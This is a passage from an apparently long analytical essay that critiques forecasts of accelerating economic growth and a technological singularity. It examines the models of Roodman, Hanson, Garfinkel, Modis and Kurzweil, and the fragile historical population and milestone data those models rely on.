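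These numbers make the defence coherent but don't establish it, because the weights are illustrative and the −3 comes from a single country. Roodman's fit to twelve thousand years of output implies a φ of about 0.2, and at that value growth would explode even with a constant population. The defence can explain the past fifty years only by using the recent estimate instead of the long-run one. Roodman also points out that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at an average of about 1.7 percent. That steadiness is hard to explain if population growth drives technology, although American firms have always been able to use ideas from abroad.

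Economists developed this explanation after growth had slowed, just as Pearl attributed missed forecasts to changed conditions. It is easier to refute than his, because it specifies the condition under which acceleration should return. If output can buy researchers, growth in world output should rise above the 5 percent of the 1960s and keep rising as the economy expands. Through 2025, growth had stayed at about 3 percent.

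## Economic history as a series of separate growth eras

Half a century of growth at 3 to 4 percent a year is hard to fit on a hyperbola. It is easier to explain if economic history consists of a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate, and the current era has not ended. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998, revised through 2000), expressed this idea mathematically.

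### Three modes and a blending rule

Hanson used 54 estimates of world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from two million BC to 2000. He assumed that output in each era grows exponentially and called each era a mode. The simplest way to combine modes is to add their outputs. A fast-growing mode that starts tiny has no visible effect for a long time. Then it overtakes the slower mode, and the growth rate of the total rises to match that of the faster mode.

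A sum of four exponentials fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The sum of exponentials had an advantage because it had eight adjustable constants and the hyperbola had three. The doubling times were 230,000 years for hunting, 860 years for farming, 58 years for a mode that Hanson found hard to interpret, and 15 years for industry. He suspected that the 58-year mode appeared only because the industrial transition had been slower than a simple sum of exponentials allows.

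So he replaced the addition with a formula that economists use for combining inputs, the constant elasticity of substitution. Two modes x and y combine into

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. When a is very large, the total equals whichever mode is bigger, so growth switches abruptly. When a is close to zero, the growth rate drifts slowly from the old mode's to the new one's. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson attributed the difference to hunters and farmers competing for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. With this formula, three modes and the same number of constants gave an average error of 1.7 percent.

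| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Doublings of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 140 times |

Hanson calculated the speed-up for hunting by comparing its growth rate with that of the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size about every 34 million years. He acknowledged that brain size is not obviously a form of economic output.

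The world economy had never grown as fast as the estimated 6.3-year doubling time for industry. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he attributed the difference to the world still being in the middle of a long transition.

### Forecasting a fourth mode

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three ratios in the table, its doubling time will be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson gave an example in which the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its usual value in 2040 and by 6 percent in 2041, when it becomes noticeable. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

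Hanson hedged the forecast, which holds "if one takes seriously" the series of modes and if future transitions resemble past ones. His abstract for the final version states only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time of days. An earlier message to a mailing list, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave about 50 years and a doubling time between one month and four years.

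The inference is even weaker than "weakly suggests" implies, because only two of the speed-ups, 250 and 140, come from economic history. A standard 95 percent prediction interval from those two values, assuming their logarithms follow a bell curve, runs from a mode half as fast as industry to one about 70,000 times faster. Adding the comparison with animal brains narrows the range to between 40 and 760 times faster, or a doubling time of three days to eight weeks, so nearly all of the forecast's precision comes from fossil data.

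The regularity also depends on the blending formula. In the sum of four exponentials, growth is about 270 times faster in the farming era than in the hunting era, but the next two speed-ups are only 15-fold and 4-fold. That version puts the next era's doubling time anywhere from about 18 days to 4 years. It fits the data almost as well as the version Hanson preferred.

The date is even harder to forecast. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got a future date, 2072, by using the sixteen doublings of animal brains, and 2067 and 2075 by counting doublings differently.

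He did test the method on earlier data, fitting it to the years up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the series he used shows 37-fold growth. The three-mode version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. However, the 37-fold figure includes a large allowance for new kinds of goods, which Brad DeLong, the economist who compiled the series, added by assumption. Without it, his figures show 19-fold growth.

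### The years since 2000

Hanson's constants can also be used to project growth after his data end. The three-mode version projects 3.8-fold growth in output between 2000 and 2025, or about 5.5 percent a year, because the industrial mode was still taking over. The sum of four exponentials projects 3.1-fold growth. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman, and growth since then brings the increase by 2025 to about 2.4-fold. Extending the allowance for new goods raises this to about 2.8-fold.

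Hanson's preferred version has therefore done clearly worse than the simple sum, and both predicted too much growth. Like Roodman's hyperbola, the three-mode version required the growth rate to keep rising, and it did not. The general idea of separate eras is still plausible, since an era of steady growth at 3 or 4 percent fits the record well. But if industry's real doubling time is 15 to 20 years, industry grew only 45 to 60 times faster than farming, and the speed-ups between eras no longer look alike.

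No new growth mode has appeared, but that is weak evidence against the forecast, because in Hanson's illustration the change comes with almost no warning. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he restated the prediction that within a century or so the economy will change, in five years or less, to doubling every month or faster. A reader replied that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction.

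Hanson also proposed an archaeological test of his model, which implies that human abilities grew smoothly through the hunting era, with no burst of creativity 50,000 years ago. He cited archaeologists who had found complex tools much earlier than expected. A single hyperbolic curve also implies smooth growth, so this evidence doesn't favour his separate growth modes over it.

### How much of the ancient record is guesswork

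In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence for what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, which holds that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He concluded that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

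Most of this research relies on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular atlases, and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how they arrived at their numbers. McEvedy and Jones wrote that there was no basis for any calculation for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but still printed totals for it. They gave 35 percent of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. In their figures, England gained exactly 750,000 people in each half of the seventeenth century.

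McEvedy and Jones also defended their world population total for the year 1 by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepted. Demographers quoted by Guinnane call this a "dangerous circularity". The circularity weakens both readings of history. If the compilers assumed steady growth in ancient times, the steady growth Hanson finds in the farming era may just reflect that assumption.

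Agreement between sources gives little reassurance because they share early population data. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, by DeLong and by the economist Angus Maddison. Both take most of their early population figures, directly or through Kremer, from McEvedy and Jones. HYDE, the database Yakovenko used for the years before 1800, also takes some of its early population figures from them.

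De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, noticed that from about 1820 to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. He used this relationship to estimate incomes for all earlier centuries from population growth alone. In his series without the new-goods allowance, income per person falls from $494 in the year 1000 to $331 in 1300, because Kremer's population figure is 360 million for 1200, 1250 and 1300, which implies no growth. Ancient output in this series is therefore derived from the population guesses, so its agreement with the population curve cannot confirm either.

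DeLong called the allowance for new goods "somewhat arbitrary", and in *WEEK 2* (DeLong, 2026), notes for his graduate course, he introduces the long-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

### How three guesses become twenty data points

An invented example shows how filling in data affects a statistical test. Suppose a historian guesses that a region had 2 million people in 1000 BC, 4 million in the year 1 and 12 million in 1000. These guesses imply growth of 0.07 percent a year in the earlier millennium and 0.11 percent in the later one. A line fits any two points perfectly, so a perfect fit to these two growth rates is not evidence of a trend.

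Now the historian fills in a figure for every century by assuming steady growth between the guesses, which gives 21 populations and 20 growth rates. An economist who regresses growth on population finds that larger populations grew faster, that population accounts for 63 percent of the variation, and that the odds of so strong a pattern arising by chance are below one in ten thousand. If the historian fills in every decade instead, the t-statistic, which measures how far a result stands out from noise, rises from 5.5 to above 18.

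The evidence is still only three guesses about population. If the population in the year 1 was 4.9 million instead of 4 million, it grew at the same rate in both millennia and there was no acceleration. The curve would also look smooth even if a plague had halved the population in 500 BC, because the values between the guesses are filled in.

The real data are nearly as fragile. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defended continuous acceleration in the discussion under Garfinkel's review, argued that growth must have sped up after the year 1, because the later rate is far too fast to have applied earlier. In Kremer's series, population grew 2.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500. At that rate it would have grown 450-fold in the previous ten thousand years, whereas the series shows only 42-fold growth. But if the population in the year 1 was 25 percent higher than Kremer's figure,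 and the population in 10,000 BC was half his figure, the two rates are about equal. Christiano conceded that errors of this size are plausible, and that the figures for those centuries may provide no information about acceleration.

Garfinkel's own regressions suggest the same. He fitted a growth rate proportional to the population raised to the power b, so that b is 0 for exponential growth and 1 for Kremer's hyperbola. Starting in 10,000 BC and gradually adding later data, he found that b was not clearly above 0 until the data reached about 1750. Weighting each interval by its length made b positive earlier, but only because of a single data point for 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. He also pointed out that a population with no growth until 1700 and 2 percent growth afterwards would give a positive b. So a hyperbola can fit the whole record well because of one or two jumps in the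 growth rate.

### Replies and newer tests

Christiano's main objection was that three exponentials need more constants than one stochastic curve and still fit the centuries after 1500 poorly. He thought the eras seemed natural mainly because people already talk about agricultural and industrial "revolutions". Garfinkel accepted part of this. He leans toward messy growth under a rough ceiling that differed between eras, rather than clean exponentials, as the most likely alternative.

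Roodman, replying in the same discussion, objected that Garfinkel had concentrated on b = 1, although any b above 0 leads to infinity, including the value in Roodman's own fit. He also argued that judging which curve fits better requires specifying how the errors behave. But he agreed that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, since output in 1820 was high relative to his own model's predictions.

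His criticism of Hanson is more basic. In a sum of exponentials, growth depends on the date rather than the state of the world, so every later revolution must have been present from the start. Hanson's industrial term doubles every 15 years, and extending it back to the year 1 gives an industrial economy worth less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a dollar. Hanson answered in the paper that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size before it can begin. This is sensible, but his equations don't include it.

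The best argument for a break around 1800 compares Britain with China, so it does not need ancient statistics. Garfinkel notes that the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution came overwhelmingly from Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. If population drives invention, China should have invented more. Christiano treats the difference as noise, because a lag of a few centuries is small over ten thousand years, and he thought China would have industrialised soon after Europe. Garfinkel replied that economic historians see almost no sign of that.

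Newer studies tend to find breaks, though they have the same problems. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that world population growth became about 4.5 times faster after roughly 5500 BCE, with long stretches that look straight on a logarithmic scale. Filling gaps in the data by assuming constant growth rates also produces such stretches. Yakovenko's stages include a jump around 1700 but none when farming spread, so his fit supports one jump rather than two.

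Archaeology provides data independent of McEvedy and Jones. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (Fajardo, Riris and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of radiocarbon dates in Colombia as a measure of human activity. Growth there became about 13 times faster around 1600 BC, with a range of 8 to 22 times. The model assumes two exponential phases, so it is better at dating a break than at showing that two phases fit better than a smooth curve. Christiano distrusts such data because changes in how people live also change what they leave behind.

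The Colombian study still fits poorly with a clearly bounded farming era, because people there managed plants more than seven thousand years before growth sped up. If other regions had their own jumps at other dates, as several radiocarbon studies that Garfinkel reviewed suggest, the world total would rise gradually even though each region's growth changed abruptly.

### What each reading implies for the future

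If history consists of separate eras, steady growth is normal and could last a long time, as AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out, though a faster mode could still begin. A single continuous curve implies that growth should already be speeding up, so each further year at 3 percent counts against it. Its forecast is therefore easier to prove wrong, and its record so far has been worse.

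A series of separate eras could still lead to a singularity. Roodman observed that if every mode is over a hundred times faster than the last, the mode after Hanson's next one could arrive within days. If each mode also lasts for a similar number of doublings, infinitely many fit into a finite time, as with Hawkins's mindsteps. Hanson expected physical limits to stop the process within a few decades.

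Garfinkel thought his findings made explosive growth less likely. But he also thought that two past jumps in growth would make at least one more jump more likely than not, at some unspecified time. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that seeing history as a series of separate eras only somewhat weakens the case for explosive growth this century. Davidson describes a more modest position that assigns some probability to explosive growth because growth has sped up before, without trusting any model of why. Two jumps can support about as much as that, and the position doesn't predict when explosive growth would happen.

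Future growth could still favour one interpretation over the other. A gradual rise in world growth from 3 percent a year to 5 and then 8 over several decades would favour the continuous curve. A jump within five years from ordinary growth to an economy that doubles in months would favour Hanson's separate eras. Growth of 3 percent a year or less until 2100 would count against both and suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a one-time event.

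## Theodore Modis's list of milestones

A milestone list has no natural unit, unlike estimates of ancient population and output, which are partly guesswork but measure something definite. The list's author decides what counts as an event, when it happened and which events to merge. Readers can trace the effect of each of Theodore Modis's decisions because he printed his raw data, explained most of his choices and revisited his forecasts for more than twenty years.

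Modis began with 20 milestones that he and some colleagues had brainstormed. A logistic curve fitted them well, but critics suspected bias in the choice of events. He therefore collected lists that other people had made for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002).

### Thirteen lists and 302 dates

The longest list, with 47 events, came from the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year. Others came from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History, a symposium on the history of life and books on human origins. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied 25 events without dates, which Modis added. Modis compiled the thirteenth list himself after studying the other twelve. The thirteen lists gave him 302 dates in total.

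Modis included his own list partly because the others neglected the twentieth century. In his appendix, no other source dates an event later than about 1600, apart from three entries that simply mark the present. Boyer's list mentions a population explosion 200 years ago and a new understanding of nature 100 years ago, but Modis assigned both dates. He therefore chose every date that determines the pace of change in his data over the last four centuries. Only his own list has entries for 50 years ago (DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy) and 5 years ago (the Internet and the human genome).

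Modis acknowledged other weaknesses in the lists he used. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he notes that one list was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class, and that only Sagan's covered the whole period with dates. Most of the rest covered one subject, such as early primates or the formation of galaxies.

### One milestone per bin

Modis reduced 302 dates to a single series by sorting them into time bins that widen logarithmically toward the past. He chose the bins so that each would contain one cluster of dates, and used the peak of each cluster to date one "canonical" milestone. This gave 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, which he dated to 1995.

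A bin counts as one milestone whether it holds one date or a dozen, so the method discards how many events the sources listed. The method also largely fixes the rate of acceleration. If bins widen by a constant ratio further back in time, their centres are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and each gap between centres is shorter than the one before by that same ratio. If 27 dates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the Big Bang, which Modis put at 15.4 billion years ago, and 50 years ago, each gap would be 2.12 times shorter than the last. The ratio in Modis's exponential fit is 2.13.

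Binning only groups the dates already in the lists, so nearly all the recent bins would have been empty if the lists had spread their events evenly over 15 billion years. But list-makers usually crowd their events toward the present, and the fitted rate then depends almost entirely on how far back the lists begin and how many clusters the analyst separates.

The order of events also hardly affects the fitted curve, which kept nearly the same shape when two milestones changed places. In the 2002 series, *Homo sapiens* emerged 555,000 years ago and people tamed fire 325,000 years ago. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, puts fire 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* about 267,000 years ago.

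### Complexity as one divided by a gap

Modis wanted to measure complexity, but found no usable definition in the literature. He reasoned that a milestone matters more if it adds more complexity, and also if the world stays unchanged for longer afterwards. So he defined

importance = change in complexity × time to the next milestone.

He then assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important, because they are all among the most important events there have been. If I is that common importance and ΔT the gap to the next milestone, the complexity that a milestone adds is

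ΔC = I/ΔT.

The units are arbitrary. With I set to 1, a gap of 45 years gives 1/45, or 0.022. This value uses no measurement of complexity. It is the reciprocal of the gap between two dates, so it depends on the date of the next milestone as much as on the date of the present one. When Modis later counted AI as a milestone dated 2023, the Internet's complexity value came out about a third higher than he had forecast, though the Internet's effect in 1995 had not changed.

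Modis acknowledged that treating the milestones as equally important is a rough approximation, but his main result depends on it being a good one. The exponential curve overshoots the last measured value, for the milestone of 1950, by a factor of about 1.6. If that milestone were 1.6 times as important as the average, the curve would fit it exactly. The milestone combines DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik, and by Modis's own rule its importance is the sum of theirs.

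The formula also gives only positive numbers. Ray Kurzweil, who used the same data to argue for a coming singularity, pointed out that mass extinctions reduce complexity. Modis replied that by the next milestone, new species had made the world more complex than before. That may be so, but the formula would give a positive value either way.

### The exponential and logistic fits

Modis plotted the complexity of each milestone against its number in the series, from 1 to 28, rather than its date. If complexity grows exponentially on this plot, each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the one before, as in Hawkins's mindsteps, so the series ends in a finite-time singularity. The alternative was the slope of a logistic curve, a bell shape that rises almost exponentially, peaks and falls symmetrically.

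Modis judged the fits by chi-square, which divides each miss by its expected error, squares the results and adds them up. A sound fit gives a total close to the degrees of freedom, the number of data points minus the number of adjustable constants. The total was 20.2 on 24 degrees of freedom for the logistic and 28.3 on 25 for the exponential, so both fits were acceptable. Modis reported these as confidence levels of 70 and 30 percent. Each is the chance that random scatter would produce a total at least that large if the curve were correct, so the two levels are not 70 to 30 odds in favor of the logistic.

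A fairer comparison, which treats the exponential as the limiting case of the bell curve with its peak infinitely far away, favours Modis more. The bell curve's one extra constant lowered chi-square by 8.1, which scatter alone would do about once in 200 tries if the errors were known. But they were not known, and for the most recent milestones, which had only one entry each, Modis "arbitrarily" assigned the average error.

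The next table compares the gaps between his last canonical milestones with the gaps that his fitted constants imply, in years.

| From | To | Actual gap | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance | Industrial Revolution | 316 | 210 | 276 |
| Industrial Revolution | Modern physics, electricity | 123 | 108 | 130 |
| Modern physics, electricity | Nuclear energy, DNA | 50 | 62 | 61 |
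| Nuclear energy, DNA | Internet | 45 | 42 | 29 |
| Internet | Next milestone | – | 38 | 13 |

The exponential fits better in the first two rows, and the curves are almost identical in the third. The logistic fits better overall because of the 45-year gap between 1950 and 1995, two dates that appear only on Modis's list. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024), he agrees that the curves describe the data about equally well except at the last point.

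Adding one more milestone, the release of the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, would have reversed the result. The last two gaps would then have been 27 and 18 years, closer to the exponential's 29 and 13 than to the logistic's 42 and 38.

Modis also chose the logistic because he holds that all natural growth follows S-curves. That argument gives no date for the peak and has sometimes led him to expect one too early. In his 2012 chapter, he put the ceiling for Internet use in the United States at 72 percent of the population and treated it as already reached, but use is now above 90 percent. His other reason was common sense. The future gaps between milestones in the exponential add up to about 25 years, so it would squeeze all the change that can ever happen into one generation. That is a good reason to reject the exponential, but it does not show that change is about to slow.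 Milestones could also keep arriving every 30 to 50 years, as they had since 1900, but he did not fit a steady rate.

As a check, Modis fitted the bell curve to 13 evolutionary transitions listed by Richard Coren. The peak fell around 1860 instead of 1990, an agreement he called exceptionally good and also fortuitous. In both fits and in the later papers, the peak falls between the last two milestones, wherever the list ends. It is at position 27.89 in a series of 28, at 12.83 in Coren's series of 13, and at 13.71 or 13.75 in the series of 14 that Modis published in 2025.

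### Gaps mistaken for dates

The 2002 paper's forecast table lists 38, 45 and 69 under "Years from now" for the next three milestones on the logistic curve, but these are the gaps between successive milestones. Modis repeated this error in the text, then a few lines later added the gaps together to get 2038, 2083 and 2152. Because the first gap starts from the Internet milestone of 1995, the correct dates are 2033, 2078 and 2146, which his later papers give. For the exponential curve, the same column lists 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0, which gives 2008, 2015 and 2018, with infinitely many more milestones following by about 2020.

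Modis also concluded from the symmetry of the bell curve that the universe is about halfway through its life, with another 15 billion years to go. In doing so, he treated the number of events that people have listed as a property of the universe.

### Kurzweil's fifteen sources

Kurzweil used Modis's milestones for several graphs in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and Modis objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of the book. Modis explains that the data came from two of his own articles, and that two of the fourteen lists in them were not independent. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of the others, and claimed evidence from 15 independent sources. Modis's complaint is justified, because an average of existing lists adds no evidence.

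Modis also criticised Kurzweil for printing R² beside his fits. R² runs from 0 to 1 and is often taken as a measure of how well a curve matches data. Modis drew two straight lines, one steep and one almost flat, and pointed out that R² between them is 1.000. R² here measures only whether two series rise and fall together in proportion. If a curve predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 where the data are 1, 2 and 3, R² is 1 even though every prediction is too low by a factor of ten.

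His later work partly addresses this objection. In 2025 he plotted fitted against actual values and reported the slope and intercept as well as an R² of 0.985. A slope near 1 rules out the error in his example. But eight of the thirteen values are less than 4 percent of the largest, so R² reflects how well three adjustable constants match the remaining five. He did not fit an exponential for comparison. In the 2006 review he wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

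### Scoring the two forecasts

*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis 2020), an update with the same title as the original, found that none of the three milestones forecast by the exponential trend had occurred. The paper on entropy and complexity, first published in a journal in 2022, counted five missed milestones and none observed in 25 years, and reaffirmed the forecast dates of 2033 and 2078.

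In 2025 Modis decided that AI was a milestone comparable to the Internet and dated it to 2023. The table compares his 2002 forecasts with this count.

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential | Logistic | Modis's count in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2008 | 2033 | 2023 (AI) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | forecast for 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | forecast for 2085–2092 |
| Total by the end of 2026 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

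The exponential forecast has failed on any reasonable reading. It predicted a new milestone every six days by 2022, and nobody compiling such a list would find that many events as important as nuclear energy.

The logistic did better but also missed. It predicted the next milestone 38 years after the Internet, and by Modis's count the gap was 28 years. The 2002 paper stated that complexity had grown fastest around 1990. By Modis's measure, the Internet milestone added about 60 percent more complexity than the one before it, three times the increase the curve allowed. With 28 more years of data, the 2025 fit therefore moves the peak to about 2015, using the same interpolation that gave 1990. This shift of about 25 years resembles the drift in Johansen and Sornette's singularity. A single new observation also moved the predicted date of the milestone after AI from 2078 to about 2051.

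The dates predicted by the exponential also change. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the thirteen values in the latest list puts the next milestone in 2028 or 2029 and the finite-time singularity around 2033 instead of 2020. The same line predicts only 13 years between the Internet and AI.

### From slower growth to decline

Modis changed what he meant by "complexity" between papers. In 2002 his bell curve showed the complexity that each milestone adds, so total complexity keeps growing after the peak, but more slowly. In his later papers the same numbers represent complexity itself, and their running total represents entropy, which he defines as information content. This turned a forecast of slower growth in complexity into a forecast of decline, although no new measurement supported the change.

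He supports the new reading with an example from the physicist Sean Carroll. Cream lying on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is a uniform mixture, but the swirls in between are complicated. Entropy rises throughout the mixing, while complexity rises and then falls. The example describes a closed system, whereas the Earth receives energy from the sun and will for billions of years, so even if the analogy holds, it gives no reason to expect complexity to peak in this century.

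Modis also notes that yearly world population growth peaked about 25 years before complexity did, roughly the time a newborn needs to start contributing. An analyst who is free to choose the lag can line up any two peaks. Modis finds it curious that the complexity peak falls within the lifetimes of the baby boomers, but he counts those lifetimes from 1934 to 2052, a 118-year window that would contain any peak near the present.

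Modis (2026) is more cautious in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. He argues that complexity "may be" at a historical peak, calls the milestones a "heuristic indicator" and expects the next cluster around 2050.

### Naming milestones afterwards

The logistic forecast gives a date for the next milestone, 2033, but doesn't specify the event. At various times Modis has suggested that it could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, or a human mission to Mars. He also mentioned Boyer's two predictions, that humans would devastate the environment and then disappear, which he had left out of the data. In 2006 he gave a range for the next milestone of 13.4 years after 1995, based on the exponential, to 38 years after, based on the logistic. AI falls inside that range, but so would almost any other candidate from the period.

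A defender of the exponential could just as easily have filled in the missing dates with the smartphone and social media for 2008, deep learning or the gene-editing tool CRISPR for 2015, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for 2018. Modis rejected such candidates because he thought people recognise true milestones at once, as they did the Internet. In 2012 he mentioned that someone had told him to include Facebook, and asked whether Thomas Edison would have thought it as important as the Internet. The 2026 list groups social media with AI in its fourteenth milestone, dated 2023.

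The date of AI is also a choice. Modis dates a milestone from when society begins to feel its effects significantly. Choosing 2012, when deep learning transformed image recognition, would give a gap of 17 years, much closer to the 13 years predicted by the exponential than to the 38 predicted by the logistic.

Part of this problem comes from inviting new contributors after the event. The 2025 study pooled 128 dates from Sagan, Boyer, Modis's own list (now credited jointly to him and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz) and 25 milestones supplied by ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two of them and two other scientists each proposed one or two events after seeing his list.

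The binning would also group the same milestones differently as time passes. In 2100, the Internet milestone will be 105 years old and the AI milestone 77. Bins that widen by a factor of about two would probably put both in one cluster, removing the 28-year gap on which the present forecasts depend.

A usable test would fix the rules in advance. Around 2040, people who had not seen the forecasts could list the most important events since 1995, with instructions on how many to name and how to date them. If they named nothing after AI, the refitted exponential would have failed again. If they named two or more later events as important as AI, the logistic would have failed. Because people tend to list too many recent events, finding no later events would be more convincing than finding two or more.

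## Ray Kurzweil's countdown chart and the bias toward recent events

In 2005 Ray Kurzweil published the best-known chart of milestones, "Countdown to Singularity", in *The Singularity Is Near*. It places events in the history of life and technology along a line that slopes down toward the present. Critics disputed where the line ends, and some proposed recency bias as a simpler explanation for it. Recency bias is the tendency of list-makers to include more events, and more fine-grained ones, from times closer to their own.

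### Reading the chart

Both axes are logarithmic. The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event took place, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next "paradigm shift", Kurzweil's term for a fundamentally new way of doing things (Kurzweil, 2006). The earliest steps in evolution took billions of years. The Cambrian explosion, when the main animal body plans appeared, took about ten million, and *Homo sapiens* evolved in a few hundred thousand.

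The points fall near a straight line with a slope of about 1, so the wait for the next event is roughly a fixed fraction of how long ago the event happened. If the fraction is a half, the next event comes 500,000 years after an event a million years ago, and 50 years after an event a century ago.

*Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a source note on the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, lists references for the chart's dates, from studies of rocks more than 3.7 billion years old to the Computer History Museum's online timeline. These references support the dates but not the choice of events. Kurzweil reported that some people accused him of plotting only the points that fitted the line. He responded by plotting fourteen lists of events from other sources, most of which, he noted, did not discuss acceleration. The points scattered more because the compilers disagreed about such things as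 when language and agriculture began, but he still found a line.

Kurzweil's use of other people's lists is a good answer to the charge that he handpicked his points, but it doesn't remove the bias if all the compilers favored recent events for the same reason.

### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil

Kevin Drum noticed in *The Singularity* (*Washington Monthly*, September 2005) that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Drum accepted Kurzweil's forecast of machine intelligence because he thought the trends in hardware and software were hard to dispute. He objected that the chart put the Singularity "right on our doorstep" instead of forty years away.

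Kurzweil replied by email, and Drum added the reply to his post. Kurzweil wrote that one cannot extend a line on a log-log plot into the future, because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot show future dates. He said such a plot shows only that a process accelerated in the past. To project a trend, he wrote, an analyst should plot time on a linear axis, look for a straight line, and check that nothing will stop the growth. He added that exponential growth never reaches a mathematical singularity.

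In early 2006 the writer Kevin Kelly discussed Drum's version of the chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that any log-log graph will show a singularity at time zero, which is always the present. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. Kelly later added drawings by Philip Winston that make a similar point on ordinary axes. An exponential curve looks almost vertical at the right-hand edge of a graph, but if the graph is extended by ten years, that part looks flatter and the curve looks steep at the new edge.

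Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and repeated that the graphs show only past acceleration. He agreed that a smooth exponential has no special point. He used "singularity" to mean something like the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than a point of infinity. He argued that exponential growth can still transform the world once it reaches a certain size. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings from 10 million nodes affected nearly everyone.

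### Where the line ends

Kelly overstated his case. If major events had come every hundred years, the chart would show a flat line at a hundred years, with no singularity. Winston's drawings are correct for exponential growth, but a hyperbola reaches infinity on the same date however anyone scales the graph. Kelly's claim about Franklin depends on recency bias, because Franklin's chart would have pointed to 1800 only if he had packed the eighteenth century with events as densely as Kurzweil packed the twentieth. If he had plotted only the events before 1800 that appear on a modern list, his most recent points would have risen above the line.

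Kurzweil was right about the axis, but even if nobody extends the line, it implies that the waits between events add up to a finite total that ends at the present, because each wait is a fixed fraction of the time left before the present. Hawkins's mindsteps all fall before the end of 2053 for the same reason. The points don't follow an exponential on an ordinary time axis either. Under an exponential, each tenfold drop in the wait would take equally long. On a line with a slope of 1, the wait shrinks tenfold between 3,000 and 300 years ago, which takes 2,700 years, and tenfold again between 300 and 30 years ago, which takes 270. Andrey Korotayev of HSE University in Moscow notes in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* that Kurzweil does not appear to have recognised the curve as a hyperbola.

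Kurzweil could have given Drum a better answer. If the hyperbola reaches infinity in 2045 instead of 2005, the time remaining after an event a thousand years before 2005 is 1,040 years instead of 1,000, a difference too small to see on the chart. After an event ten years before 2005, it is 50 years instead of 10, so the next event should take five times as long to arrive as the straight line implies. Major inventions in 2005 would then be about twenty years apart instead of a week.

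The two curves separate only in the last century or so. Kurzweil's last point is thirty years before the present, and there the waits differ by a factor of about 2.3, which scatter in the lists could easily hide. The chart therefore cannot distinguish a singularity in 2005 from one in 2045, and it gives no support to 2045, the date Kurzweil preferred. He based that date on trends in computing.

Kelly reposted his essay in 2026 and still called the singularity an illusion that always seems about to happen. A reader objected that a phase transition is a change in the rules and does not depend on the rate of change. Kelly agreed and wrote that one could come "any day now". His argument is a good reason to distrust a date read off the chart, but it has no bearing on whether machine intelligence will cause such a change.

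### Twenty-eight events with no history in them

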